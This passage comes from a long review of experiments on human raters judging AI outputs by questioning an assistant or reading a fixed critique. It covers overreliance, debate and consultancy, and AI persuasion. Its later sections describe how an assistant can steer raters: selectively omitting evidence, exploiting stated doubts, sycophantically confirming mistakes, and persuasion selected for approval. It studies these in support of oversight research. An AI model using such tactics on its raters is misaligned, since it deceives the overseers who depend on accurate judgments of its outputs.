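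This confidence was justified, because the chatbot did not make up its replies. A language model translated each question into a short program, the system ran that program on the predictor, and a template turned the result into a sentence. The dashboard contained the same facts, but participants had to search for them. Two questions about the most important features took several steps to answer on the dashboard and accounted for almost half of the mistakes people made with it. Slack and colleagues found that conversation is a quick way to get information. They did not ask anyone to judge whether a prediction was right, so they could not measure overreliance or whether conversation improves judgment.

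### More conversation, more overreliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on this question in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided alone, then saw a model's prediction and could change their minds. The model was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. A second could look through five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. Three more groups each got the same explanations through a different chatbot: one offered set questions to choose from, one offered the same questions but also drew attention to the facts the participant had called important, and one ran on GPT-4 and accepted any question.

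| Explanation | Final accuracy | Adopted the model's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot with set questions | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot that used the participant's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and every group scored below the 70% they would have got by always agreeing with the model. The last column, which is more informative, shows how often people who had been right when the model was wrong kept their answer. They did so 57% of the time with no explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. The rate was significantly lower with each of the four kinds of explanation than with none, and significantly lower with the GPT-4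 chatbot than with the dashboard.

The largest drop therefore came from having any explanation at all. Moving from the dashboard to a chatbot with set questions made little further difference, but free conversation removed most of the remaining resistance. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot adopted right answers about as often as those with the dashboard, so free conversation did not offset the lost resistance by helping people accept good advice.

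This is the clearest evidence so far that a conversation can make people more credulous than a fixed display of the same information, but it has weaknesses. The model was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person had at most three chances to resist its wrong advice. The GPT-4 group was a follow-up that was not in the study's registered plan. The dashboard was also not strictly a fixed text, because people chose which charts to open.

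He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to an *illusion of explanatory depth*: people who receive explanations think they understand the model better than they do. Across the whole experiment, people who felt they understood the model better did tend to overrely on it more. But the GPT-4 group's results fit this account poorly. That group resisted wrong advice least, yet it reported slightly less trust in the model than the groups with the dashboard or the simpler chatbots. Free conversation also did not make people feel significantly more strongly that the explanations were complete, clear or useful.

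A different measure suggests that these participants deferred to the model without following its reasoning. All participants named the three facts that had most influenced their decision, and the researchers compared these with the facts that had most influenced the model. The GPT-4 group's reasons differed most from the model's, yet the group's final decisions matched the model's 89% of the time. Tiredness is another possible cause, since the GPT-4 group's sessions averaged 62 minutes, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

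### A chatbot against a list of answers

The most recent experiment uses a better version of fixed text. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, had 42 people predict how many bicycles a hire service would rent out in a given hour. Everyone saw a model's prediction and charts of how temperature, wind, time of day and other factors had affected it. Half could also question a chatbot based on a large language model, while the other half could read answers to common questions, which the researchers had collected in an earlier trial.

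The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so that it made mistakes an ordinary person might notice, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants first practised on 16 cases with their chatbot or list of answers, and learned the true number each time. Then they made predictions for new cases without this help, and took a test on how the model worked and where it went wrong.

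| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals (the model's own was 121) | 101 | 98 |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% right | 47% right |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% right | 31% right |

On average both groups beat the model, which no group did in the loan experiment. None of the three differences between the groups came near significance. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that a much larger sample would probably not change this, but their results are too imprecise to support such confidence. The results are compatible with the chatbot group's prediction error being anywhere from about 10 rentals smaller to 15 larger than the other group's, a wide range given that people's whole advantage over the model was 21. The participants also made little use of either kind of help.

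The theory of interactive proofs would nonetheless predict this result for questions that can be anticipated, as these could, since the written answers covered questions that earlier participants had asked. A chatbot would be more likely to show an advantage where each case raises a question that nobody foresaw.

Kruschel and colleagues did not measure overreliance directly. Half the predictions in their practice cases were bad, which probably made participants more suspicious than usual. They surveyed participants' trust and satisfaction but left those results for a later paper, so the test scores can't be compared with how well participants felt they understood. Participants took the test without the help, so the experiment also measured what they had learned from it, whereas a rater judging an output can usually keep the assistant open.

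### From a prediction to a long text

People deciding on a loan and people rating medical advice both form a view, see a model's answer, get a fluent explanation for it, and have to decide whether to change their minds. The finding that people abandon right answers more readily after talking to GPT-4 could well apply to raters, because it concerns how people respond to an adviser rather than the adviser's knowledge of loans.

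The results on accuracy apply less well to rating AI answers. An explanation of a prediction shows which factors influenced the model, such as the applicant's income. It is accurate even when the prediction is wrong, since an applicant who looks reliable can still fail to repay, so there may be no false statement for questions to reveal. The ibuprofen answer does contain a false sentence, which a rater may discover by asking what the three drugs do to the kidneys. Questioning can therefore uncover more in a long text than in a prediction. However, the assistant may invent support for the false sentence, a risk that was absent from the loan experiment.

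A few studies are closer to the case of text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small group of people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. Sending follow-up messages did not make them more accurate. They agreed with ChatGPT's answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. Inconsistent replies often prompted people to ask more, but the numbers are too small to show whether this helped them.

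*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found a benefit from interaction without questions. People looked for mistakes in a model's step-by-step reasoning, shown as plain text, as a display they could play through one step at a time, or as a diagram they could explore. Those with the interactive displays found mistakes more accurately than those with plain text and took no longer. Those with the diagram were best at locating the faulty step. The model could not reply, so it could not talk anyone out of an objection. Some of what people hope to gain from a conversation may come from examining a text piece by piece at their own pace.

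As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have given raters the same critic both as a chat partner and as a fixed text. *CritiqueCrew* (2026), which is similar in form, compares a conversational critic of visual designs with standard industry tools. A second experiment is designed to separate the effect of the critic's several expert roles from the effect of how people interact with it. But its users are designers improving their own work, not raters deciding whether someone else's output is correct.

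The missing trial would not be hard to design. All raters would judge the same mix of sound and flawed outputs, with help from a critic that is sometimes wrong. One group would only read its critique, a second would read the critique and then question the critic, and a third would read the critique and another rater's conversation with the critic. If the third group did as well as the second, the benefit of questioning would come from the extra information, and developers could pay one person to question the critic and have many others read the conversation. If the third group did worse, raters would need to choose their own questions.

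## The effort and skill that questioning demands

Raters who choose their own questions need to know what to ask, and every question takes time. Bowman and colleagues have the fullest record of how people learn to do this, in the several pages of notes that each participant sent them. Participants saw the right answer after answering each question, so they had some basis for their advice. But the notes describe what participants believed had helped, and the researchers did not test the techniques against each other.

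### What participants learned to ask

On exam questions, participants asked for single facts and definitions before they asked for help with the whole question. They had found the assistant fairly reliable on facts but poor at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Asking for facts first also kept them from seeing a verdict too early. One participant wrote that this helped them "not get primed into believing false answers".

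Another technique was to turn each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation before each one. If the assistant called two options true, the participant knew something was wrong. Participants also asked the assistant to go through its reasoning step by step, and corrected the steps they knew were mistaken. The assistant usually accepted these corrections, but it sometimes accepted participants' misunderstandings just as readily.

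For the stories, participants asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the text. If the assistant paraphrased instead, they searched for an unusual term from its reply, such as "radium gun". Some also built facts they had already confirmed into their questions, asking, for example, why a character was not at the party instead of whether he was there. This can produce a more specific reply, but if the rater is mistaken, an assistant that goes along with misunderstandings may invent a reason.

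This invented example combines the first two techniques. A rater who knows nothing about hormones pastes in an exam question about which hormone raises blood calcium. The options are calcitonin, parathyroid hormone, insulin and aldosterone. The assistant picks calcitonin, "the hormone that regulates calcium". The rater resets the conversation and asks only what calcitonin does to blood calcium. "It lowers it," the assistant replies, "mainly by slowing the breakdown of bone." After another reset, the rater asks whether parathyroid hormone raises blood calcium, and the assistant says it does.

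The second reply contradicts the first, and the third suggests a better answer. The rater did not need to know any biology, but had to notice that "regulates" could mean either raising or lowering. If they had asked whether calcitonin regulates calcium, the assistant could truthfully have said yes, and the rater would have been more confident in the wrong answer.

### Minutes and messages

Conversations about the exam questions averaged 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets. Testing four options in four separate conversations takes three resets, so participants cannot have done this on more than about two-thirds of the questions. On the stories, where they had only five minutes, the averages were 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets, so they almost never did it there.

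In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants took a median of 29 minutes to answer four questions, or about seven minutes each, after an 18-minute tutorial. At that rate, checking 10,000 outputs would take almost 1,170 hours. Khan and colleagues report more than 1,000 hours of work for 6,476 verdicts, which is at least nine minutes each. That figure includes verdicts on finished transcripts, so it does not show how much time the questions added. But judges who asked questions had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round.

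Few researchers report how long people take to read a fixed text about an output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. People took six or seven seconds per item when they saw only GPT-4's verdict, and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw its written reasons. The reasons did not significantly improve their accuracy and made them more likely to accept wrong verdicts. The texts being explained were very short, so a critique of a long answer would take longer to read. At the reading speed Bowman and colleagues assumed for their stories, a 300-word critique takes one or two minutes.

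However, checking a text can take far longer than reading it. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent about 20 minutes researching each written answer, almost three times as long as participants in the first study spent on a question. A critique saves time only if the rater trusts it or can check it quickly.

### Questioning human experts

A good test of questioning needs an adviser who argues well, even for the wrong answer. AI models in 2023 often argued badly for wrong answers, so Michael and colleagues mainly used people as advisers. Their 19 participants took turns as advisers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

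The task resembled Khan's, with two possible answers, a story the judge could not read, and short verified quotations from it. In each round, the judge could write questions or comments and gave a probability for each answer before the advisers replied. A consultant had twice as much space per round as each debater. The judge decided when to stop.

Michael and colleagues ran debate and consultancy with human advisers and with GPT-4. Judges could ask questions in all four combinations.

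| Adviser and set-up | Sessions | Accuracy | Rounds | Information gained per round | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

With human advisers, judges were significantly more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Debates took 68% as many rounds, but each round contained about 31% more text, so judges read only about 11% less in total. The difference in quotations was larger, with debaters showing the judge 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%.

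The comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June. Judges may therefore have had more practice by the time they questioned consultants, which would make debate's advantage look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the significance test treats all the sessions as independent, although the same few people took part in many of them.

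How good a questioner seems also depends on the consultant. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time if the consultant was human and 87% of the time if it was GPT-4. GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended the right one (74%). The 87% is therefore a poor guide to how people would do against a more persuasive model.

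### When to stop asking

Michael and colleagues ranked the judges by a score that rewarded accuracy and discouraged long sessions:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is immediately certain of the correct answer and stops there scores 0, and one who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Confident mistakes lower the score much further. A judge who gives the correct answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3 before any deduction for length.

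This explains how judges in human consultancies could be right 74% of the time and still score an average of −1.24, worse than if they had flipped a coin at the start. Someone who is right 74% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure averages about −1.18 before any deduction for length. Always claiming to be 74% sure would raise that average to −0.83. Questioning a lone expert made judges more accurate, but their scores didn't benefit because they became too confident in their wrong answers.

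The formula also shows when another round is worthwhile. If a judge is 80% sure of an answer, and has an 80% chance of being right, the expected score for stopping now is

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72

The judge's remaining uncertainty is thus 0.72 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin flip. Another round carries a penalty of 0.05 points, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to reduce this uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits, to below 0.67.

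Suppose the next round is equally likely to leave the judge 90% sure or 70% sure. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.675 bits, which is slightly too high to justify the round. But if the round also has about a 1 in 50 chance of producing a quotation that proves the judge wrong, it is just worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected benefit is more than twice what is needed to justify the round. A judge who is fairly sure should therefore usually continue if an opponent has yet to reply.

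Judges often gave nobody a chance to answer the reasoning behind their verdict. In 25% of the mistaken debates the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 8% the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. The percentages imply only 24 mistaken debates, so these were eight cases. Michael and colleagues do not report how many correct verdicts came after one round, so stopping early may have been common among good judgments too. They suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. Khan and colleagues fixed their sessions at three rounds partly to avoid early stopping.

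In consultancy, judges arguably continued for too long. They averaged four rounds, even though each round gained them only 0.01 bits on average, far less than the penalty of 0.05 points per round. In human debates, where each round gained them 0.09 bits, they stopped after an average of 2.7 rounds.

### Evidence that questions failed to reveal

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts in their main experiment. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Another 14% involved a judge who trusted the consultant despite having no plausible evidence, and 11% involved inattention. Michael and colleagues found that the main problem was the same with human consultants, where it accounted for 52% of mistakes.

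The 74% includes the static consultancies, in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, so it only partly measures how well people ask questions. Khan and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two forms.

It is also unclear how many of these failures a better questioner could have avoided. Michael and colleagues describe cases in which careful questioning produced the right evidence. But if a judge asks whether anything in the story contradicts the consultant's claim and receives no such passage, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. More questions may not settle this if the judge cannot search the story, as Bowman's participants could.

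In a debate, the opposing debater does much of this work for the judge. In Khan's debates, judges most often reached a wrong verdict because the debater on the right side chose poor quotations (67% of mistakes). Judges did not have to work out which passage was missing, but they still had to pay attention. Inattention contributed to 25% of the mistakes there and to 38% in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues. In a survey during Khan's trials, 75% of the judges who replied said debates were easier to judge than consultancies.

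### How much judges differ

Some people seem to be much better at judging than others. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and the top half of judges were each right at least 90% of the time. If everyone had an 84% chance of being right in every debate, two judges chosen in advance would get 36 out of 36 only about once in 500 attempts. The researchers picked these two after seeing the results, which makes the record less remarkable, but it is still hard to explain by luck alone.

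Khan and colleagues found that judges' performance varied more in consultancy than in debate. Nearly all of the difference came from cases where the consultant defended the wrong answer. In those cases, some judges did very well and others very badly. This suggests that differences in skill matter most when a rater faces a misleading adviser alone.

Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because each judge faced only about 11 consultants who were defending a wrong answer. Even if every judge had a 65% chance of being right in such cases, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. But the researchers had removed the weakest 9 of their 30 recruits before the experiment, so an unselected group might vary more.

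Pooling verdicts reduces the effect of these differences. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six judges per question, giving confident verdicts more weight, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had seen a separately generated debate, so pooling also reduced the effect of the debaters' lapses. However, six judges cost six times as much as one.

### Whether the skill can be taught or predicted

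Recchia and colleagues gave their participants the techniques from Bowman's notes as written guidelines, but this short tutorial was not enough to make them more accurate than the model on unfamiliar questions. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because every participant received it. Khan's judges had a week of practice in which they saw the correct answers, followed by an hour or two of training in stating their confidence, but there was also no untrained group to compare them with.

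Even a simple scoring rule can be hard to teach. Khan and colleagues first showed judges a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many judges thought they could maximise it by always expressing maximum confidence. The researchers replaced the score with a calibration exercise.

General reasoning ability only weakly predicted who would do well. After the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants took four tests. Accuracy on the main task correlated with numeracy (0.25) and skill at syllogisms (0.15), but not significantly with the other two measures. Numeracy was no longer a significant predictor in the fuller statistical models.

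The study could not have found a strong correlation, though, because each person answered only four questions. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, luck on four questions would add more than twice that much variation. Even a perfect measure of skill would then correlate only about 0.4 with their scores. The true link with numeracy could therefore be fairly strong. An experiment with 50 questions per person would give a much clearer answer.

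Agreement with other judges looks like a more promising predictor. When Khan and colleagues checked their selection of judges afterwards, ranking people by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Measuring agreement is useful for oversight because it needs no answer key. But it works only if the majority is usually right. If a model misled most raters, the few who noticed would be ranked as the worst judges.

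Experience in the subject can make people more sceptical without making them more accurate. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 47 trained tutors accepted GPT-4's wrong verdicts less often than 48 people recruited online. But the tutors also rejected more of its correct verdicts, and were right 71% of the time overall, compared with 75% for the online recruits. The tutors were much younger on average (22 against 39), so experience may not explain the difference. Participants could only read GPT-4's output, and experts might do better if they could ask about the points they doubted.

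Recchia and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from people how to question. They gave GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's approach on a new question, writing both sides of the conversation. They repeated this for every participant on 72 questions, on which the model alone scored 75%. Participants would earn a £6 bonus if their conversations raised that score by ten points, but nobody earned it. The best score, 84.9%, came from imitating a participant whose conversations were unusually long.

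Even that gain may have had little to do with skilful questioning. Recchia and colleagues think the long conversations mainly gave the model more steps to reconsider its first answer, much as telling it to reason step by step would. The gain was also the best of 192 results, so luck probably helped. Models that already reason at length before answering would have less to gain. The test is weak evidence about whether people can learn the skill, since a person could take in explanations and practise in ways that a weak model with one example could not.

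Half the participants knew about the bonus beforehand, but they did no better than the rest. Paying them for each correct verdict might have motivated them more than the bonus, which depended on how well a model could copy them.

### Signs of overreliance in a conversation

People's behaviour during a conversation might identify good questioners, even if tests given beforehand cannot. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the chatbot to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged. They measured overreliance by how far these errors affected people's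 final work.

People who relied on the chatbot too much tended to copy whole passages without editing them. In the travel task, they copied and pasted five or six times a minute, while people who relied on it less did so one to three times. In the ranking task, they went back to the chatbot before placing each item. People who relied less on it often read the task carefully first, read the chatbot's reply, and then ranked the items on their own.

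Nine people in the ranking task paused, typed and deleted text, and then challenged the chatbot, but still relied on it heavily. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant said they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". Liu and colleagues think such users noticed that something might be wrong but did not check it elsewhere. Asking a sceptical question is therefore a poor sign of good judgment unless the rater can also assess the reply.

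The evidence for this pattern is weak. It comes from nine people in one of 18 separate analyses, and it shows a correlation, so the follow-up questions may not have caused the overreliance. The chatbot was also instructed to defend its errors. An ordinary model might have admitted some of them, although it might also have abandoned correct claims under pressure.

A participant who relied on the chatbot less asked it what conditions on the moon were like and how to use each item, then ranked the items themselves. Bowman's participants had a similar habit of asking for facts before asking for an answer.

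Liu and colleagues suggest that software could detect these patterns and intervene. For example, if someone kept sending nearly identical questions, the software could recommend an outside source or ask a clarifying question instead of defending the answer again. They have not yet tested whether this would help, and they say they have too little data to build a reliable detector.

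## How an assistant can steer the rater

The chatbot that persuaded sceptical users in the moon-survival task had instructions to defend its errors. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, but a conversation with one can still lead a rater to a wrong verdict. The assistant may show only part of the evidence, answer the rater's stated doubts without addressing the real problem, agree with the rater's mistakes, or produce a plausible reply to every objection.

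### How a conversation misleads

An assistant can mislead a rater with true evidence by leaving out part of it. Suppose the rater asks for the official advice on ibuprofen and the kidneys. The assistant quotes a real warning for people with kidney disease but omits the next line of the leaflet, which warns everyone who takes lisinopril with a diuretic. The wrong answer now looks better supported than it did before the rater asked.

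Human consultants were good at hiding or obscuring evidence in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. This contributed to 52% of the judges' mistakes in human consultancy (13 of 25 wrong verdicts, as inferred from the percentages). Consultants as a group quoted more of the story than debaters did, so a large amount of quoted evidence did not indicate that the decisive passage was included. Michael and colleagues expect the problem to get worse when questions draw on more material and when experts are better at obscuring it.

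Questions also reveal what the rater is unsure about, which the writer of a fixed text has to guess. In the same experiment, the consultant could see the probabilities that the judge stated in each round, so a dishonest consultant could track which arguments were working. In about six of the 25 cases, the consultant appealed to a false intuition that the judge held. A rater who asks whether a short course of ibuprofen is safe reveals a worry about the length of treatment, and a reassuring paragraph about short courses may end that worry without mentioning the two other drugs.

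An assistant sometimes reinforces a rater's own mistake. Suppose the rater believes that food protects the kidneys as well as the stomach, and asks whether the man will be fine if he takes the tablets with meals. An agreeable assistant replies that taking them with food is a good idea. The rater now treats the assistant as a second source for the belief, although the assistant has only repeated it. Bowman's participants noticed that their assistant sometimes accepted misunderstandings as readily as corrections. A fixed critique cannot reinforce a mistake by agreeing with the rater, because its text does not depend on what the rater says.

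Finally, an assistant can make more claims than the rater can check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models argued for positions on British policy, averaging 294 words per reply and about 37 checkable claims per conversation. People were almost unable to tell when the claims were false. The share of false claims barely correlated with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

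Raters may also stop objecting too soon. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with people about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. They saw little point in trying to persuade something whose position they thought was fixed. Although a rater doesn't need to persuade the assistant, they do need to keep questioning it about weak points.

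### Intent and training to please

Holding back a passage because it refutes the answer comes close to deliberate deception, since the assistant has to recognise that the passage matters and be working towards a particular verdict. In consultancy, the researchers give the assistant that goal in its instructions.

An assistant can come to agree with raters through training alone, without anyone intending to deceive them. If raters give higher scores to replies that share their view, RLHF trains the model to share it. Training can reward soothing answers to a stated worry in the same way. It could even lead the model to omit exceptions, including the one about lisinopril, if answers with fewer awkward exceptions get better scores.

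Some evidence suggests that lying on purpose adds little to an assistant's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told one version of Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information. It made more false claims than a version told simply to give facts and evidence, but it was not more persuasive. Across all their experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and false claims had no extra effect after controlling for the total. The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate, probably because they made so many claims. A developer who looks only for signs of deceptive intent could therefore miss most of the steering.

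### Consultants selected to persuade

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues tested what happens when consultants get better at winning approval. At each turn, the consultant model wrote several candidate arguments (16 in the main experiments), and GPT-4-Turbo, which had not read the story, picked the one it rated most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo also gave the verdicts, so this *best-of-N* selection favoured arguments that appealed to the judge, much as RLHF does, but without retraining the model. In other versions, a model criticised the consultant's draft and the consultant revised it.

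As consultants won more often, the judge's accuracy fell, because selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so selection could improve the arguments for wrong answers more, and it gave the consultants making them a chance to find deceptive approaches.

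Arithmetic could account for part of the fall. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the judge agrees with a consultant who is right, and *w* the share in which the judge agrees with one who is wrong. Each kind of consultant appears half the time, so

accuracy = ½ + (r − w)/2

Suppose *r* is 80% and *w* is 60%, which gives an accuracy of 60%. Now suppose better arguments let consultants win half of the verdicts they used to lose, whether they are arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. Then *r* rises to 90% and *w* to 80%, and accuracy falls to 55%. Accuracy falls because the wrong consultants had more lost verdicts to win back. If consultants always won, accuracy would be 50%. Khan and colleagues added that end point to their data when they drew their trend lines, so the lines partly reflect this arithmetic.

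The same change would be harder to notice with an ordinary assistant that argues for its own answer. If the assistant is right 75% of the time, the rater's overall accuracy rises from 70% (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40) to 72.5% (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20). A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would record an improvement, even though the rater now catches 20% of the assistant's errors instead of 40%.

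Khan and colleagues did not test different amounts of selection on human judges. In a smaller trial with 32 questions, consultants based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were much less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo was. But those models were weaker to begin with, so the trial does not isolate the effect of selection.

The 2025 persuasion experiments come closer, although they measured opinions instead of verdicts. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, this model chose from at least 12 candidate replies. When open Llama models wrote the replies, this method moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

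### What conversation adds to a fixed message

The same experiments contain the clearest comparison between conversation and fixed text. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, while others discussed the issue with the same model for about nine minutes on average. Conversation moved opinions further than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message moved opinions about 7 points and conversation a little over 10.

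A conversation differs from a fixed message in length as well as format, and length matters a great deal. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with 43 elite competitive debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. They also tested a model limited to human message lengths and writing speeds.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
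|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted model was no more persuasive than the debaters. Its conversations lasted as many turns as before, so it wrote roughly 350 words in total instead of about 1,900. Cutting the text by four-fifths removed about 30% of the original effect of around 14 points. Some of the advantage of conversation over a 200-word message therefore probably comes from the extra text. Neither set of experiments compared a conversation with a fixed text of the same length, which would be the relevant test for raters.

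Argyle et al. (2025), however, found that interaction with an AI was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, which found that results varied widely. Among the main reasons were the model, the topic and whether the study used a conversation or a one-off message.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the topic came up over eight weeks. Other participants had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much.

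This is reassuring about assistants that slip biased remarks into unrelated work, but less so about questioning, because a rater who asks an assistant to justify an answer is having the open kind of conversation. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments, and one likely reason is that few people will sit through a long argument with a chatbot. Raters will, because developers pay them to. The effects fade, but that doesn't help raters much because they submit their verdicts within minutes. In the 2026 experiments, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

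### Why a change of opinion is not a rating error

Policy questions have no answer key, and someone who comes to support a policy more after hearing 37 claims about it may have learned something useful. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Opinion shifts measure both together, even though a rater is supposed to change their mind when the assistant gives a good reason.

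A shift in a rater's confidence also does not always change their verdict. If a rater thinks there is a 45% chance that the ibuprofen answer is sound, a 13-point increase takes them to 58% and reverses their judgment, but a rater who starts at 20% ends at 33% and still rejects the answer. Persuasion should therefore do the most damage among raters who are nearly undecided, who are also the most likely to ask for help.

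Whether the change is an error depends on which side was right, and in most persuasion studies the researchers assigned the side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, chose a topic where the facts usually support one side. Almost 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and truth had no consistent advantage, although arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes. People who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the other group rated theirs, and they trusted AI more afterwards. This suggests that a rater's impression is poor evidence of whether a conversation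 was helpful.

Conversation can correct mistakes by the same means. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items (a headline and an image) were real or AI-generated. The participants gave a verdict, discussed it with GPT-4o, and judged again. The chatbot could search the web. It argued with people who were wrong and agreed with people who were right. Accuracy rose by 21% on average during these sessions.

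However, the researchers had first tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. On the remaining items, moving towards the chatbot's view always meant moving towards the truth. The experiment therefore shows that conversation conveys a correct view well, but not what happens when the view is wrong. By the fourth week, the participants' unassisted accuracy on new items had also fallen by 15.3%, mainly because they missed more fakes. If raters are similar, months of agreeing with a reliable assistant could leave them less able to catch its rare mistakes.

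### Fixed text steers too

Whoever writes a fixed critique also chooses what to include, and the rater can't ask for the rest. A critique can draw the rater's attention to its objections and away from a flaw it doesn't mention. It can also *anchor* a rating, meaning the rater starts from the critique's implied verdict and adjusts too little.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small test whose results are consistent with anchoring. It used one borderline scientific paper, which its four original reviewers had scored 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people read the same critique by ChatGPT-5.1, which contained no score, and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique drew the ratings together. But only two of the four chose to consult the paper itself, so the other two had little else to base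 their ratings on. With one paper and four people, chance could easily explain the result too. If the effect is real, it would matter for RLHF, because close agreement between raters who read the same critique would be weak evidence that they were right.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

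No style of explanation improved accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. More forceful writing did not increase reliance further. With the extreme version, reliance seemed to fall back slightly and people took much longer to decide. A neutral explanation was apparently enough to make people less discerning, so a developer could not prevent this by asking for a neutral tone.

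These participants found out after every case whether they had been right, but still did not learn to discount the explanations. Fixed text can thus produce overreliance without adapting to anyone. It cannot confirm a rater's private mistake or answer an objection. A developer can also inspect it before thousands of raters read it, which nobody can do for replies that depend on each rater's questions.

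### How well the safeguards work

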